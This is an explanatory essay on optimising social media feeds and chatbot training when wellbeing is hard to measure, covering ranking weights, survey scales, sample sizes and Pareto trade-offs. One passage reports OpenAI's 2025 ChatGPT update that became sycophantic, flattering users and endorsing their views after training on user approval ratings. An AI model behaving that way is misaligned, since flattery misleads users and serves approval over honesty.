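# Optimising a system for several goals when wellbeing is hard to measure

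## Goals, metrics and the systems that optimise them

Many systems people use every day work by making a number as large as possible. A social media feed scores each post and shows the highest-scoring posts first. A company that trains a chatbot scores the chatbot's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, the score has to represent several things people want, some of which are much easier to count than others.

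A company's feed might have to earn revenue, host good conversation, offer variety and leave users feeling better, or at least no worse, for having read it. The company can measure revenue exactly, but good conversation has no unit. The number of comments is the obvious substitute, though an ugly argument also produces plenty of comments. Variety could mean a mix of topics, authors or political views, so someone has to choose a definition. Wellbeing is even harder to measure because it concerns a person's life over months, and nobody can infer that from a click.

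A *goal* here is an outcome that people care about, whether or not anyone measures it. A *metric* is a number computed from data to track a goal. When nobody can measure the goal directly, the metric is a *proxy*. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) treats most metrics as proxies, because a single measurement rarely captures everything people mean by a value. In 2017 and 2018, for example, Facebook changed several of its ranking systems to take account of "meaningful social interactions", a measure that *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes as an explicit proxy for wellbeing. Unlike wellbeing, interactions were something Facebook could count every day.

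An *objective* is the single score that a system's builders want it to maximise, and an *optimiser* is whatever searches for ways to raise that score. The optimiser may be an algorithm, or a team of managers who keep the changes that improve their metrics and drop the rest. When an objective combines several metrics, the system multiplies each one by a number, its *weight*, before adding it to the total.

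### How a post gets its place in the feed

Recommender systems pick items for each person from a large pool. They mostly follow the same plan, which Stray, Halevy and colleagues describe in simplified form. Moderation removes posts that break the rules. A fast, crude filter then cuts the pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate for the user, typically with a weighted combination of predicted responses and other signals, and the highest-scoring items go into the feed.

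Suppose the formula has three terms:

score = 1 × (chance of a click) + 10 × (chance of a comment) + 0.5 × (quality)

The post is a furious complaint about a new parking ban. From the user's past behaviour, the model predicts a 0.30 chance of a click and a 0.05 chance of a comment. A separate classifier rates the post's quality at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With weights of 1 for clicks, 10 for comments and 0.5 for quality, the post scores 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.90. A first-aid guide has a 0.20 chance of a click, a 0.01 chance of a comment and a quality of 0.9. It scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.75, so the complaint is ranked above it.

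Doubling the quality weight from 0.5 to 1 gives the complaint a score of 1.00 and the guide 1.20, so the guide now ranks above the complaint, even though the posts and the user are the same. The order switches once the quality weight passes about 0.71, and the company cannot determine from the data whether to set the weight above or below that point.

Some real formulas are nearly this short. MySky, a feed that runs on the social network Bluesky, shows users the weights and lets them adjust them with sliders. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reproduces settings in which a post's predicted engagement and its constructiveness each have a weight of 0.50, with a further slider for politics.

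X, formerly Twitter, computes the same kind of sum with many more terms. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* lists some of the reactions that X's model predicts for each post: positive ones such as likes, replies, shares and long viewing, and negative ones such as blocks, mutes and reports. According to Antipov's Russian trade-press report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), X added the weights it uses to the public code on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a commentator's reading of that code, counts about sixty predictions. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post −234.

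The weights multiply the predicted chance that this viewer will like or report the post, and the formula contains no running count of either. It is therefore wrong to claim, as some people did, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). If the chance of a report is one in ten thousand, the report term lowers the score by about 0.023, which a 5 per cent chance of a like is enough to offset.

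Variety needs separate treatment because it is a property of the whole list rather than of any single post. X's code handles it after adding up each post's score. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent, the third keeps 43.75 per cent, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25 per cent. MySky likewise applies its penalties for repeated authors and topics after the ranking. So even when a system's formula is published, it only partly determines the feed.

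A computer can sort by score in a fraction of a second. Staff also optimise the system, more slowly, by repeatedly revising the weights. Writing about the code that Twitter released in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that platforms often tweak their weights and that Twitter had already updated the weights file once since the release. X still revises its weights. According to Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, from early December 2026, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in four steps.

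Companies that train chatbots use a similar sum, but they apply it during training. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to prompts, and trainers rate each response with several *reward signals*, which are scores for such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. These signals take the place of the feed's predicted clicks and comments. The trainers then adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a faulty update to ChatGPT, attributes the model's behaviour after training to the set of signals and their relative weighting. A feed's engineers can change a weight and get a new order the next time someone opens the app, but changing the weights on a chatbot's reward signals means training the model again.

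### Clicks, quality scores and two kinds of survey

The terms in a ranking formula come from different kinds of data, and the differences matter a good deal for wellbeing. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of these kinds of data. It grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms.

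*Engagement* is anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching. Users produce it by using the product, so a platform has many orders of magnitude more of it than of any other evidence about what people value. It is also ambiguous, because someone who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may be responding to the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

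People also engage with things they object to. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 randomly selected X users about 19 personal values on a standard scale, then scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. X's algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a user's values than posts in line with them. "Engagement is easy to measure," Epstein said of the platforms' reliance on it. The study measured stated values, not wellbeing, and a person may have good reasons to read things they disagree with. Epstein conceded that a feed re-ranked by values could echo the user's own tastes. Still, the study is fairly direct evidence that engagement, the most plentiful metric, can conflict with what people say they care about.

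A *quality score* rates an item and is the same for every viewer. Its scale has a clear good end and a clear bad end. Examples include scores for spam, toxicity and informativeness. Paid raters assign some of these scores, classifiers trained on human labels assign others, and a few come from fixed rules.

In an *item-level survey*, a platform asks a user about one post, for instance whether it was worth their time. Platforms survey a small random sample of users, so the answers are sparse, but they do not come mainly from the heavy users who produce most clicks and comments. To use the answers in ranking, engineers train a model to predict how each user would answer about each post. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using such surveys. The predictions are rough. One platform reported a typical correlation of around 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model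 accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the actual answers.

A *user-level survey* asks about a person's experience as a whole, such as their satisfaction with the app, bullying in the past seven days or their life satisfaction in general. Almost all questions about wellbeing are of this kind. They do not fit the ranking formula, which scores posts one at a time, because their answers are not attached to any post. Someone who reports feeling worse after three months has seen thousands of posts, and the answer does not show which of them to move down.

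User controls, such as blocking an account or asking to see less of something, are another source of information. On most platforms, no more than a few per cent of users use these controls, except for the follow button.

### Four senses of "maximise"

Critics often accuse platforms of maximising engagement, and the platforms often deny it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this accusation can mean four things, because companies use metrics as objectives at four levels.

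| Level | How the company uses the metric | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | As a target for a team or the whole firm | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal | To compare, over 6 to 12 months, users who received new features with a holdout group who did not | Change in views, daily active users and quality |
| Launch test | To decide, after 1 to 2 weeks, whether to release one change | Change in clicks, views and quality |
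| Ranking formula | To score each post for each user | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

A *holdout* is a group of users the company keeps on the old version for months so that it can measure the effects of the new one.

Quality appears at all four levels, but revenue, the easiest goal to count, appears only at the top. Stray, Halevy and colleagues note that in many settings optimising content does not translate directly into revenue, and that even services funded by advertising often use separate systems to choose posts and advertisements. So revenue, too, tends to affect the ranking of posts through a proxy, because people who click and come back will see more advertisements. Retention, the industry's term for people coming back, cannot go straight into the formula either, because daily users are counted for a whole service rather than for each post. Engineers would like to find the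 weights that maximise long-term retention, but according to Cunningham and colleagues this is a hard statistical problem with no agreed method.

A company can measure wellbeing at one level and not at the others. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its "meaningful social interactions" changes with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general wellbeing. The survey measured wellbeing at the second level, but the formula itself contained predicted interactions. A two-week launch test would have been too short to show most effects on a person's life, so a company in this position could release many changes that passed their tests before any wellbeing measure changed. A chief executive can also announce wellbeing as a company goal, but the feed will stay the same until someone gives the goal a metric and puts that metric into the launch rules or the formula.

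OpenAI's faulty update shows the same gap in a chatbot. In April 2025 the company added a reward signal that drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When it tested the update with a small number of users before launch, it also looked at such ratings, along with usage and side-by-side preferences. User approval therefore counted both in training and in the decision to release. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, the habit of flattering users and endorsing whatever they think or feel. So avoiding it was a company goal, but no launch evaluation tracked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the numbers looked good. OpenAI released the update and began to withdraw it three days later.

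The levels also matter in court. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026 over whether Instagram is addictive, the plaintiff's lawyer, Lanier, reminded Mark Zuckerberg that he had told Congress he did not give the Instagram team goals for increasing time spent. The Daily Journal reported that Lanier then showed jurors internal "milestones" that projected a rise in daily use from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these showed an effort to maximise scrolling and called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. When questioned about a 2016 email that set out an aim of raising time spent by 12 per cent over three years, he said "we changed that" (Good Morning America, 2026). Whether or not Instagram did this, a company can drop time spent as a team goal but keep predicted viewing time in its formula, or reject at launch any change that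 lowers use, so a denial about one level does not settle what happens at the other three.

Anyone who wants to add a wellbeing metric to such a system, at any level, has to work out the trade-offs. Improving wellbeing may reduce revenue or conversation, and it is far from obvious that anyone can quantify these losses, or even tell whether the system has reached the Pareto frontier, where no goal can improve without another getting worse. They also have to ask what else the metric will change. Posts compete for the same few places, so a new term can reorder all of them, and Stray, Vendrov and colleagues warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait while increasing addiction. They also need to know how much of this they can foresee before release, when the only evidence comes from past data, short tests and the judgement of people like OpenAI's uneasy testers.

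## Why wellbeing is hard to measure

Before a company can put wellbeing into its launch rules or ranking formula, it has to decide what to ask users. Wellbeing covers several things, and people's answers about them don't necessarily rise and fall together.

The OECD's guidelines for national statistics offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), divide people's own view of their lives into three components. *Life evaluation* is a considered judgement of how life is going, usually measured by life satisfaction. *Affect* is how someone feels at a particular time, for instance calm or worried. *Eudaimonia*, or flourishing, is the sense that one is living well, doing worthwhile things and growing as a person. The parent of a newborn might report a day of exhaustion and worry, a stronger sense of purpose than ever, and much the same life satisfaction as last year.

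Community wellbeing is the wellbeing of a group, such as a town or the members of an online forum. Stray (2020) explains in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* that researchers usually assess it by combining official statistics with survey answers. Satisfaction with a product is different, because people can be very pleased with an app that makes no difference to how their lives are going.

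| Concept | Typical question or statistic | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied are you with your life? (0–10) | Life in general, "these days" |
| Momentary feeling | How happy, worried, calm or sad did you feel? (0–10) | Yesterday |
| Flourishing | Are the things you do worthwhile? (0–10) | Life in general, with no set period |
| Community wellbeing | Voter turnout, air pollution, feeling safe at night | A town, a country or another group |
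| Satisfaction with a product | How was your experience today? | One session, or the whole app |

Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a holdout test, Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people who gave the product the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5 per cent. Yet general wellbeing did not change in the 100,000-person survey mentioned earlier. The gain in satisfaction was tiny, and other questions about the feed, such as whether it was relevant, gave results that were barely significant or not significant. Still, a team that looked only at top ratings would have recorded a small success. The Facebook results are a reason to distinguish satisfaction from wellbeing, although Stray, who also studied YouTube's surveys of user satisfaction, treats the two as analogous for the purposes of analysis.

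### The standard questions

The most widely used instrument is a single question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". By 2023, close to 90 per cent of OECD countries were measuring life satisfaction in national household surveys.

The exact wording of the life satisfaction question comes from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which puts it first in a set of three questions that takes about a minute. The other two are about how worthwhile people find the things they do and how much pain they have felt over the past seven days. A survey with room for only one question should use the one on life satisfaction.

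Interviewers measure feelings by asking people how they felt yesterday. They ask about happiness and sadness separately, because a person can feel a good deal of both in one day. Any one person's day may have been unusual, so the answers are useful only for large groups. The OECD considers these questions unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and would prefer at least 5,000.

Small details of a survey can change the answers. The OECD recommends asking wellbeing questions near the start, and never straight after questions about income, politics or being a victim of crime. People tend to report higher wellbeing over the phone than face to face, and lower wellbeing on the web, though this last difference may be small. A platform that surveys people inside its app, just after they have been scrolling, therefore cannot reliably compare its users' average with the national one. It can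 still compare two groups of users who see the same question in the same place.

Broader instruments combine many indicators. The OECD's Better Life Index includes life satisfaction, household income, rooms per person, long-term unemployment, air pollution, voter turnout and the homicide rate. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has a recommended practice called IEEE 7010 for assessing how automated systems affect human wellbeing. According to Stray, it collects existing measures from the Better Life Index, the World Health Organization, the World Values Survey and other sources. Using these measures is better than hastily inventing a wellbeing score, because specialists have deliberated over them at length. But many of the indicators describe whole countries, so a measure such as rooms per person can't help an engineer decide whether a feed should give more weight to comments.

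### Do the answers track wellbeing?

When someone rates their satisfaction as a 7, nobody can directly check whether that number is correct. In *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, Kaiser and Oswald (2022) instead compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they had moved house, separated, changed jobs or gone into hospital by the next. They used long-running surveys from Germany, the UK and Australia, with about 700,000 observations.

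In 9 of 12 comparisons, the single satisfaction number predicted these events better than a set of economic and social facts, including income, employment, education and marital status. The margins were often small. For moving house in Germany, the satisfaction model scored 0.091 and the other model 0.089, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. But even a tie would be hard to explain if people chose their numbers at random.

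This is good evidence that people can report on a part of their lives. It is less useful to a platform that wants to know about life as a whole, because these people rated particular things and then left the ones they disliked. The equivalent for an app would be a satisfaction score that predicts who deletes it. The company already has retention figures for that, and they do not measure whether anyone's life has improved.

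Researchers have not even agreed on what flourishing is. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, cite a review that found 45 versions of the concept and 63 measures. They also relay the criticism that life satisfaction questions, which ask individuals to rate their own lives, assume a rather Western idea of the self and leave out things that more collectivist traditions value, such as duty and social harmony. Stray cites research finding that the life satisfaction question is similarly reliable across cultures. Both could be right, since a question can produce consistent answers everywhere and still miss much of what people in some places mean by a good life.

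Even narrower questions are hard to word well. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found significant differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. They also struggled to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had reduced the severity of the bullying users reported, but not its prevalence. A yes-or-no question about bullying would not have detected the improvement.

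Wellbeing is hard to infer from people's behaviour without asking them questions. Docherty and Biega considered how the criteria in a questionnaire for internet addiction, which requires a person to meet five of eight, would appear in a platform's engagement data. Only two were likely to leave a visible pattern: needing more and more time online, and repeatedly trying and failing to cut down. Platforms have no data on criteria such as lying to relatives about internet use or putting a job at risk, so even complete engagement records could not establish that someone meets five. The visible patterns are ambiguous too, because a long absence followed by heavy use might be a relapse or the end of a holiday without a signal. Researchers still dispute whether internet addiction is a clinical disorder, but the same problem applies to any measure that depends on life offline.

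### Is one person's 7 the same as another's?

Two people who feel the same may rate their wellbeing differently. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 online workers calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. The workers differed substantially in how they used the scale, and these differences were related to demographics. A gap between the average scores of two age groups, for example, could partly reflect differences in how they use the scale.

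Random assignment deals with much of this. If a computer randomly chooses who gets a new feed, generous and grudging scorers should be about equally common in both groups. But researchers still won't know how large a difference in wellbeing each step on the scale represents.

Suppose everyone on the old feed answers 6 on a wellbeing survey. On the new feed, half answer 9 and half answer 4, which gives an average of 6.5, so the new feed looks better. That comparison assumes that every step on the scale is worth the same amount of wellbeing. If each step between 4 and 6 is worth 1.25 units and each step between 6 and 9 is worth 0.8, half the users gain 2.4 units and the other half lose 2.5. With the same answers, average wellbeing is then lower on the new feed.

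In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) worked out the conditions under which survey answers alone can establish which of two groups is happier on average, and concluded that these are unlikely ever to hold. Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a particular statistical distribution. Bond and Lang showed that unless happiness is exactly as spread out in one group as in the other, assuming a different distribution can reverse the ranking. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that the conditions held in none of them.

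The new feed ranks at least as high as the old one, whatever the spacing between points on the scale, if at least as many people answer 1 or more, 2 or more, and so on up the scale. In the example above, more people on the new feed answer 7 or more but fewer answer 5 or more, so the ranking depends on the spacing.

Kaiser and Oswald's data give some evidence that the steps on a satisfaction scale are roughly equal. The chance that someone would leave a home or a job fell by roughly the same amount with each extra point of satisfaction. If the steps were very unequal, we would expect jumps. The evidence is indirect, because people's readiness to leave could itself vary in a way that hides uneven steps.

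In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 people in the US and UK to answer the life satisfaction question and then arrange the numbers on its scale along a line, with the gaps they had in mind when they answered. The researchers scored each arrangement from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale with a single jump. Among those who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.174, so most people's steps seem to be only modestly uneven.

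Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated some 28,000 results from 73 published papers on wellbeing. About 25 per cent could change sign under a plausible respacing of the scale, and about 60 per cent could if any respacing were allowed. Bond and Lang's objection therefore applies to most of these results only if implausible respacings are allowed.

The feed example would be in that minority. Its uneven steps score only about 0.05 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, well within the plausible range. Its result is fragile because large groups of users moved in opposite directions, which an average hides. Kaiser and Lepinteur found fewer reversals among precise estimates and in natural experiments, where chance or policy divides people into groups. This is encouraging for platforms, whose tests are randomised and often very large.

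The findings about relative size are less encouraging. The effects of unemployment and income on wellbeing mostly kept their signs, but the ratio between them changed substantially under mild respacing. A company that wants to trade wellbeing against revenue needs to know an effect's size as well as its direction, and the size is less reliable.

Comparing medians would avoid the spacing problem, because stretching the scale cannot change which group's middle person is higher. But with only eleven possible answers the median rarely moves, so the OECD recommends the mean. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) argues that statistical analysis of such answers can reveal a weighted average of a change's effects on people's happiness, even though it cannot rank groups by mean happiness. A company can therefore learn from a randomised test, as long as it does not read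 the result as the exact average effect across its users.

### Small effects need enormous samples

A company that uses the life satisfaction question despite its faults will probably find that the answers hardly change when it changes its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically shift broad measures such as wellbeing and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) after one to six months. The SD measures how widely the answers spread. If it is 2 points on the 0–10 scale, 0.05 SD is a tenth of a point, which is how much the average would rise if one user in ten moved up by one point.

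The number of people needed to detect such an effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose a test compares the average answers of two groups with *n* people in each. In SD units, the standard error of the difference, meaning its typical variation by chance, is √(2/*n*). Under the usual 5 per cent rule, researchers call a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80 per cent chance of passing that mark, the true effect *d* has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Setting *d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives:

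n per group = 15.7 / d²

For an effect of 0.05 SD, this comes to about 6,300 people in each group. For 0.01 SD it is 157,000, since an effect five times smaller takes 25 times as many people. These figures count only people who complete the survey. If one user in twenty responds, the company has to ask more than three million people in each group to detect the smaller effect, and then consider whether those who answered resemble those who did not.

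If Facebook's sample of 100,000 was split evenly, the survey could reliably detect an effect of about 0.018 SD. Its null result is therefore fairly strong evidence against an average effect much larger than that, but the survey could easily have missed one of 0.01 SD. An effect too small for almost any survey to find can still matter a great deal. On a service with a billion users and the same SD of 2 points, 0.01 SD is equivalent to 20 million people moving by a whole point.

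Narrower outcomes are easier to change. In an internal study, Instagram found that hiding the number of likes reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 per cent, but found no effect on general wellbeing. Social comparison is only one of many influences on how people's lives are going, so a small reduction in it has a much smaller effect on their overall rating. Wellbeing may therefore have improved by too little for the study to detect.

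How a company offers a feature can dilute the effect further. According to a 2021 internal Meta document, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Even if hiding likes raised the wellbeing of that 0.72 per cent by 0.5 SD, a very large effect, the average across all users would rise by less than 0.004 SD.

An average can also hide a serious harm to a few people. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diet videos may be fine for most viewers but could harm someone with an eating disorder. If a change lowers wellbeing by 0.3 SD for one user in ten and does nothing to the rest, the average falls by 0.03 SD, which takes about 17,400 people per group to detect. Among the affected users alone, about 175 per group would be enough. But the company has to know in advance who they are, because a team that searches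 through dozens of subgroups will find some apparent effects by chance. At the workshop, staff from several platforms reported often seeing large differences in how groups of users respond, while others thought such differences were rare.

### No effect on individuals, no effect on society?

Even a very large test that finds no difference between users can miss a ranking change's effects on society. The test compares people who have the new ranking with people who do not, so it cannot detect any effect that reaches both groups equally.

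Suppose a platform gives 1 per cent of its users a feed that favours angry headlines. Publishers are still writing for the other 99 per cent, so the test users see much the same articles in a different order. Once everyone has the new feed, editors notice that angry headlines get more readers and write more of them. The news then becomes angrier for everyone, including people who have never used the platform. A holdout group kept on the old feed would not reveal the change, because its members read the same news.

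Something like this seems to happen, as many publishers report that ranking affects them in ways that experiments on individuals do not capture. This doesn't prove that feeds harm society, and such experiments could miss benefits in the same way. Researchers could compare whole towns or countries instead, but there are far fewer of them, and people in different places read each other's posts.

### Causes outside the system

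Docherty and Biega object more fundamentally that wellbeing depends heavily on income, housing, discrimination, access to health care and other conditions that no platform controls. They cite research that found people with high stress and low self-esteem gaming excessively as an escape. Taking away the game would not reduce their stress. They compare nudging users towards healthier habits to putting a band-aid on a broken leg, and worry that if companies treat wellbeing as a matter of screen habits, inequality will no longer be discussed. They also don't want platforms to fill the gaps in what they know by collecting more data about people's private lives, which they consider invasive.

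The objection is right about the level of wellbeing, which depends on much besides the feed. Users may become happier because of an economic boom, and a platform with excellent ranking may still have many miserable users. The objection is weaker against a randomised test, because both groups face the same rents and job market on average, so a difference between them can still be due to the feed. Outside causes make that difference harder to detect, because they make people's answers vary widely and the feed's effect is small by comparison. They can also make the same change good for one person and bad for another.

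Objective indicators do not solve this problem. In Medical Xpress (2019), Lang says countries should focus on indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage, and Bond says several measures are better than one "seductive" summary score. Counting deaths avoids the question of whether a rating of 7 means the same thing for two people. But longevity is even harder for a platform to influence than life satisfaction, and most changes in longevity will have nothing to do with the feed.

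### Loneliness and chatbots

Researchers face the same problems when they study chatbots, where much of the concern is about loneliness and dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers split participants into nine groups by assigning each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

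The assigned conditions had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the amount of use was not randomly assigned. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may use the chatbot more, or a bad month may lead to both.

The trial was also too small to rule out effects of the size common in ranking experiments. Each of the three modes had about 327 people, so by the formula above, a comparison between two modes could reliably detect a difference of about 0.22 SD or more. Comparing two of the nine groups, with about 109 people each, raises that minimum to 0.38 SD. Adjusting for people's starting scores would lower these minimums, though hardly enough to reach 0.05 SD. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants. If split into two equal groups, a comparison between them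 could reliably detect only differences of about 0.41 SD or more.

Everyone in Fang and colleagues' trial had a chatbot, so there was no group without one for comparison. To learn whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to assign people to different amounts of use, including none, and get them to keep to those amounts long enough for any effect to appear. They would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 SD.

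## Trade-offs between goals and the weights that settle them

Even a company that could measure wellbeing accurately would have to decide how much engagement or revenue to give up for it. Sometimes it would not have to give up any, because a feed that nobody has found yet would be better on every goal.

One option *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options that no other available option dominates. Suppose a company has scored four possible feeds for engagement and wellbeing, where higher scores are better.

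| Feed | Engagement | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 9 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 7 |

B dominates A, so a company that runs A can raise both engagement and wellbeing by moving to B. Nothing dominates B, C or D, so those three feeds form the frontier. A company that runs B can raise wellbeing only by moving to D and losing engagement.

Suppose the company with feed A tests only D. Engagement falls from 6 to 4 and wellbeing rises from 3 to 7, so the team reports that improving wellbeing reduces engagement. That is true of D, but the company could have raised both by choosing B. Any claim about a trade-off therefore depends on whether the system was already on the frontier. Finding one better option proves that it was not, but testing can hardly prove that it was, since there are always more feeds to try.

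Some trade-offs also disappear with time. Cunningham and colleagues describe what happened when YouTube moved "trashy" and sensational videos down its rankings. After three weeks people were watching 0.5 per cent less, but after three months they were watching more than a holdout group. Facebook ran the reverse test by removing some of the quality terms from the formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. At either company, a team that looked only at the first few weeks would have concluded that ranking for quality reduces engagement.

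### Five new rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could improve feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X by changing the ranking themselves. Their 9,386 participants were American adults who used these sites on a desktop computer and agreed to install a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025.

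Two of the alternatives only reordered existing posts and comments. *Uprank Bridging* moved up those that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage. On average, these two algorithms moved a post by about 30 per cent of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions. *Diverse Approval* replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable. *Add News* inserted posts from 95 credible news sources.

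The main target was affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about their own party and about the other one. Across the five algorithms it fell by 0.027 SD. On a 100-point warmth scale the gap shrank by about 1.5 points, while in the United States it has been growing by about 0.6 points a year. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants averaged about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X at their desktops, so active time changed by roughly −7 per cent on Facebook and +11 per cent on X.

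If X's ranking already maximised the time people spend there, changing it should have reduced that time, as it did on Facebook. Stray and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume every platform is on the frontier between "good for society" and "good for business".

The results are less consistent when each algorithm is considered separately. A dagger marks a result that is significant at the 5 per cent level.

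| Algorithm | Polarisation (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |
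| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |

The overall figures for time may describe only the two bridging algorithms, not all five. They match the paper's figures for those two to within a thousandth of a minute, and a simple average of the five gives a rise on X of about 0.13 minutes a day, not 0.32. Diverse Approval clearly reduced time on X. The argument about the frontier still holds, because it needs only one algorithm that raises time on X while lowering polarisation, and the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" algorithm did both.

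It is harder to say that this algorithm dominates X's own ranking. Each participant answered one set of questions about polarisation while the extension was changing up to three sites, so the reduction may not come from the changes to X. Time spent on X is also only a proxy for what is good for its business. The extension left advertisements in their places, so more time on X probably meant more advertisements seen, but it could not change what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place. X would also have to pay to classify every post.

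Dominance is rarer when there are more goals, because a new feed has to do no worse than the old one on every goal. The researchers asked whether participants had recently had a meaningful connection with others on each site, learned something useful there, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. An index of the answers worsened by 0.038 SD overall. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes account for most of that, perhaps because news is often unpleasant, or because these algorithms inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Add News therefore reduced polarisation but worsened the index, and someone has to decide whether the trade-off was worth it.

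The researchers detected no effect on wellbeing, which they measured with five questions about the previous two weeks, such as how often people had felt cheerful, calm or rested. The estimate was −0.003 SD with a standard error of 0.019, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.04 SD to a rise of about 0.03. Ranking usually has small effects on wellbeing, so that range would cover most of the benefits or harms a platform could expect. The experiment is good evidence that X could reduce polarisation without users spending less time there, but it leaves open whether X or any other platform could improve wellbeing without that loss of time.

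### Switching the ranking off

Much of the evidence that healthier feeds reduce use comes from experiments with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. Facebook and Instagram gave such feeds to some users during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. Cunningham and colleagues put the average fall over three months at 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. They also cite a group of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016. Those users saw about 38 per cent fewer posts a day.

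The effect may depend on what people are used to. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 finished. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD. Switching the other way lowered it by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant. Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarisation or wellbeing.

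Switching the ranking on moved political opinions in a conservative direction, and switching it off did not move them back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was off. So a person's chronological feed after years of ranking differs from the one they would have had without it.

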